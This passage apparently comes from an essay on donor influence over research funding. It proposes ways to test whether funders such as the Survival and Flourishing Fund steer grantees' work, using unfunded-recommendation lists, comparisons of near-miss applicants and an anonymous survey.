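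Some of this evidence already exists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn gave, to help applicants find other donors. If work on labor and democracy appeared much more often there than among the grants he funded, that would suggest that the donor, not the evaluators, was the obstacle. Manifund makes proposals public on its platform, so anyone can look up which ones weren't funded. A related project, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its $1 million, screened out 143, endorsed 91 and funded 33. Sorting the applications by subject at each stage would show whether any concerned labor and, if so, where they dropped out.

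Researchers would also need to follow people over time to detect steering. They could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, and see what both groups were working on three years later. If the two groups began with similar interests and only the winners moved toward the donor's favorite subjects, the grants probably caused the shift. If both groups kept their original interests, the donor was mostly selecting people who already shared its interests.

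That method would still miss people who never applied. In an anonymous survey, researchers and campaigners could say what they would work on if they had five years of salary with no conditions, and whether they had ever dropped a project because they expected a donor to dislike it. Their answers would depend on memory and candor, but the survey would cost very little compared with the grants. The donors could pay for it, provided someone else wrote the questions and published the results.
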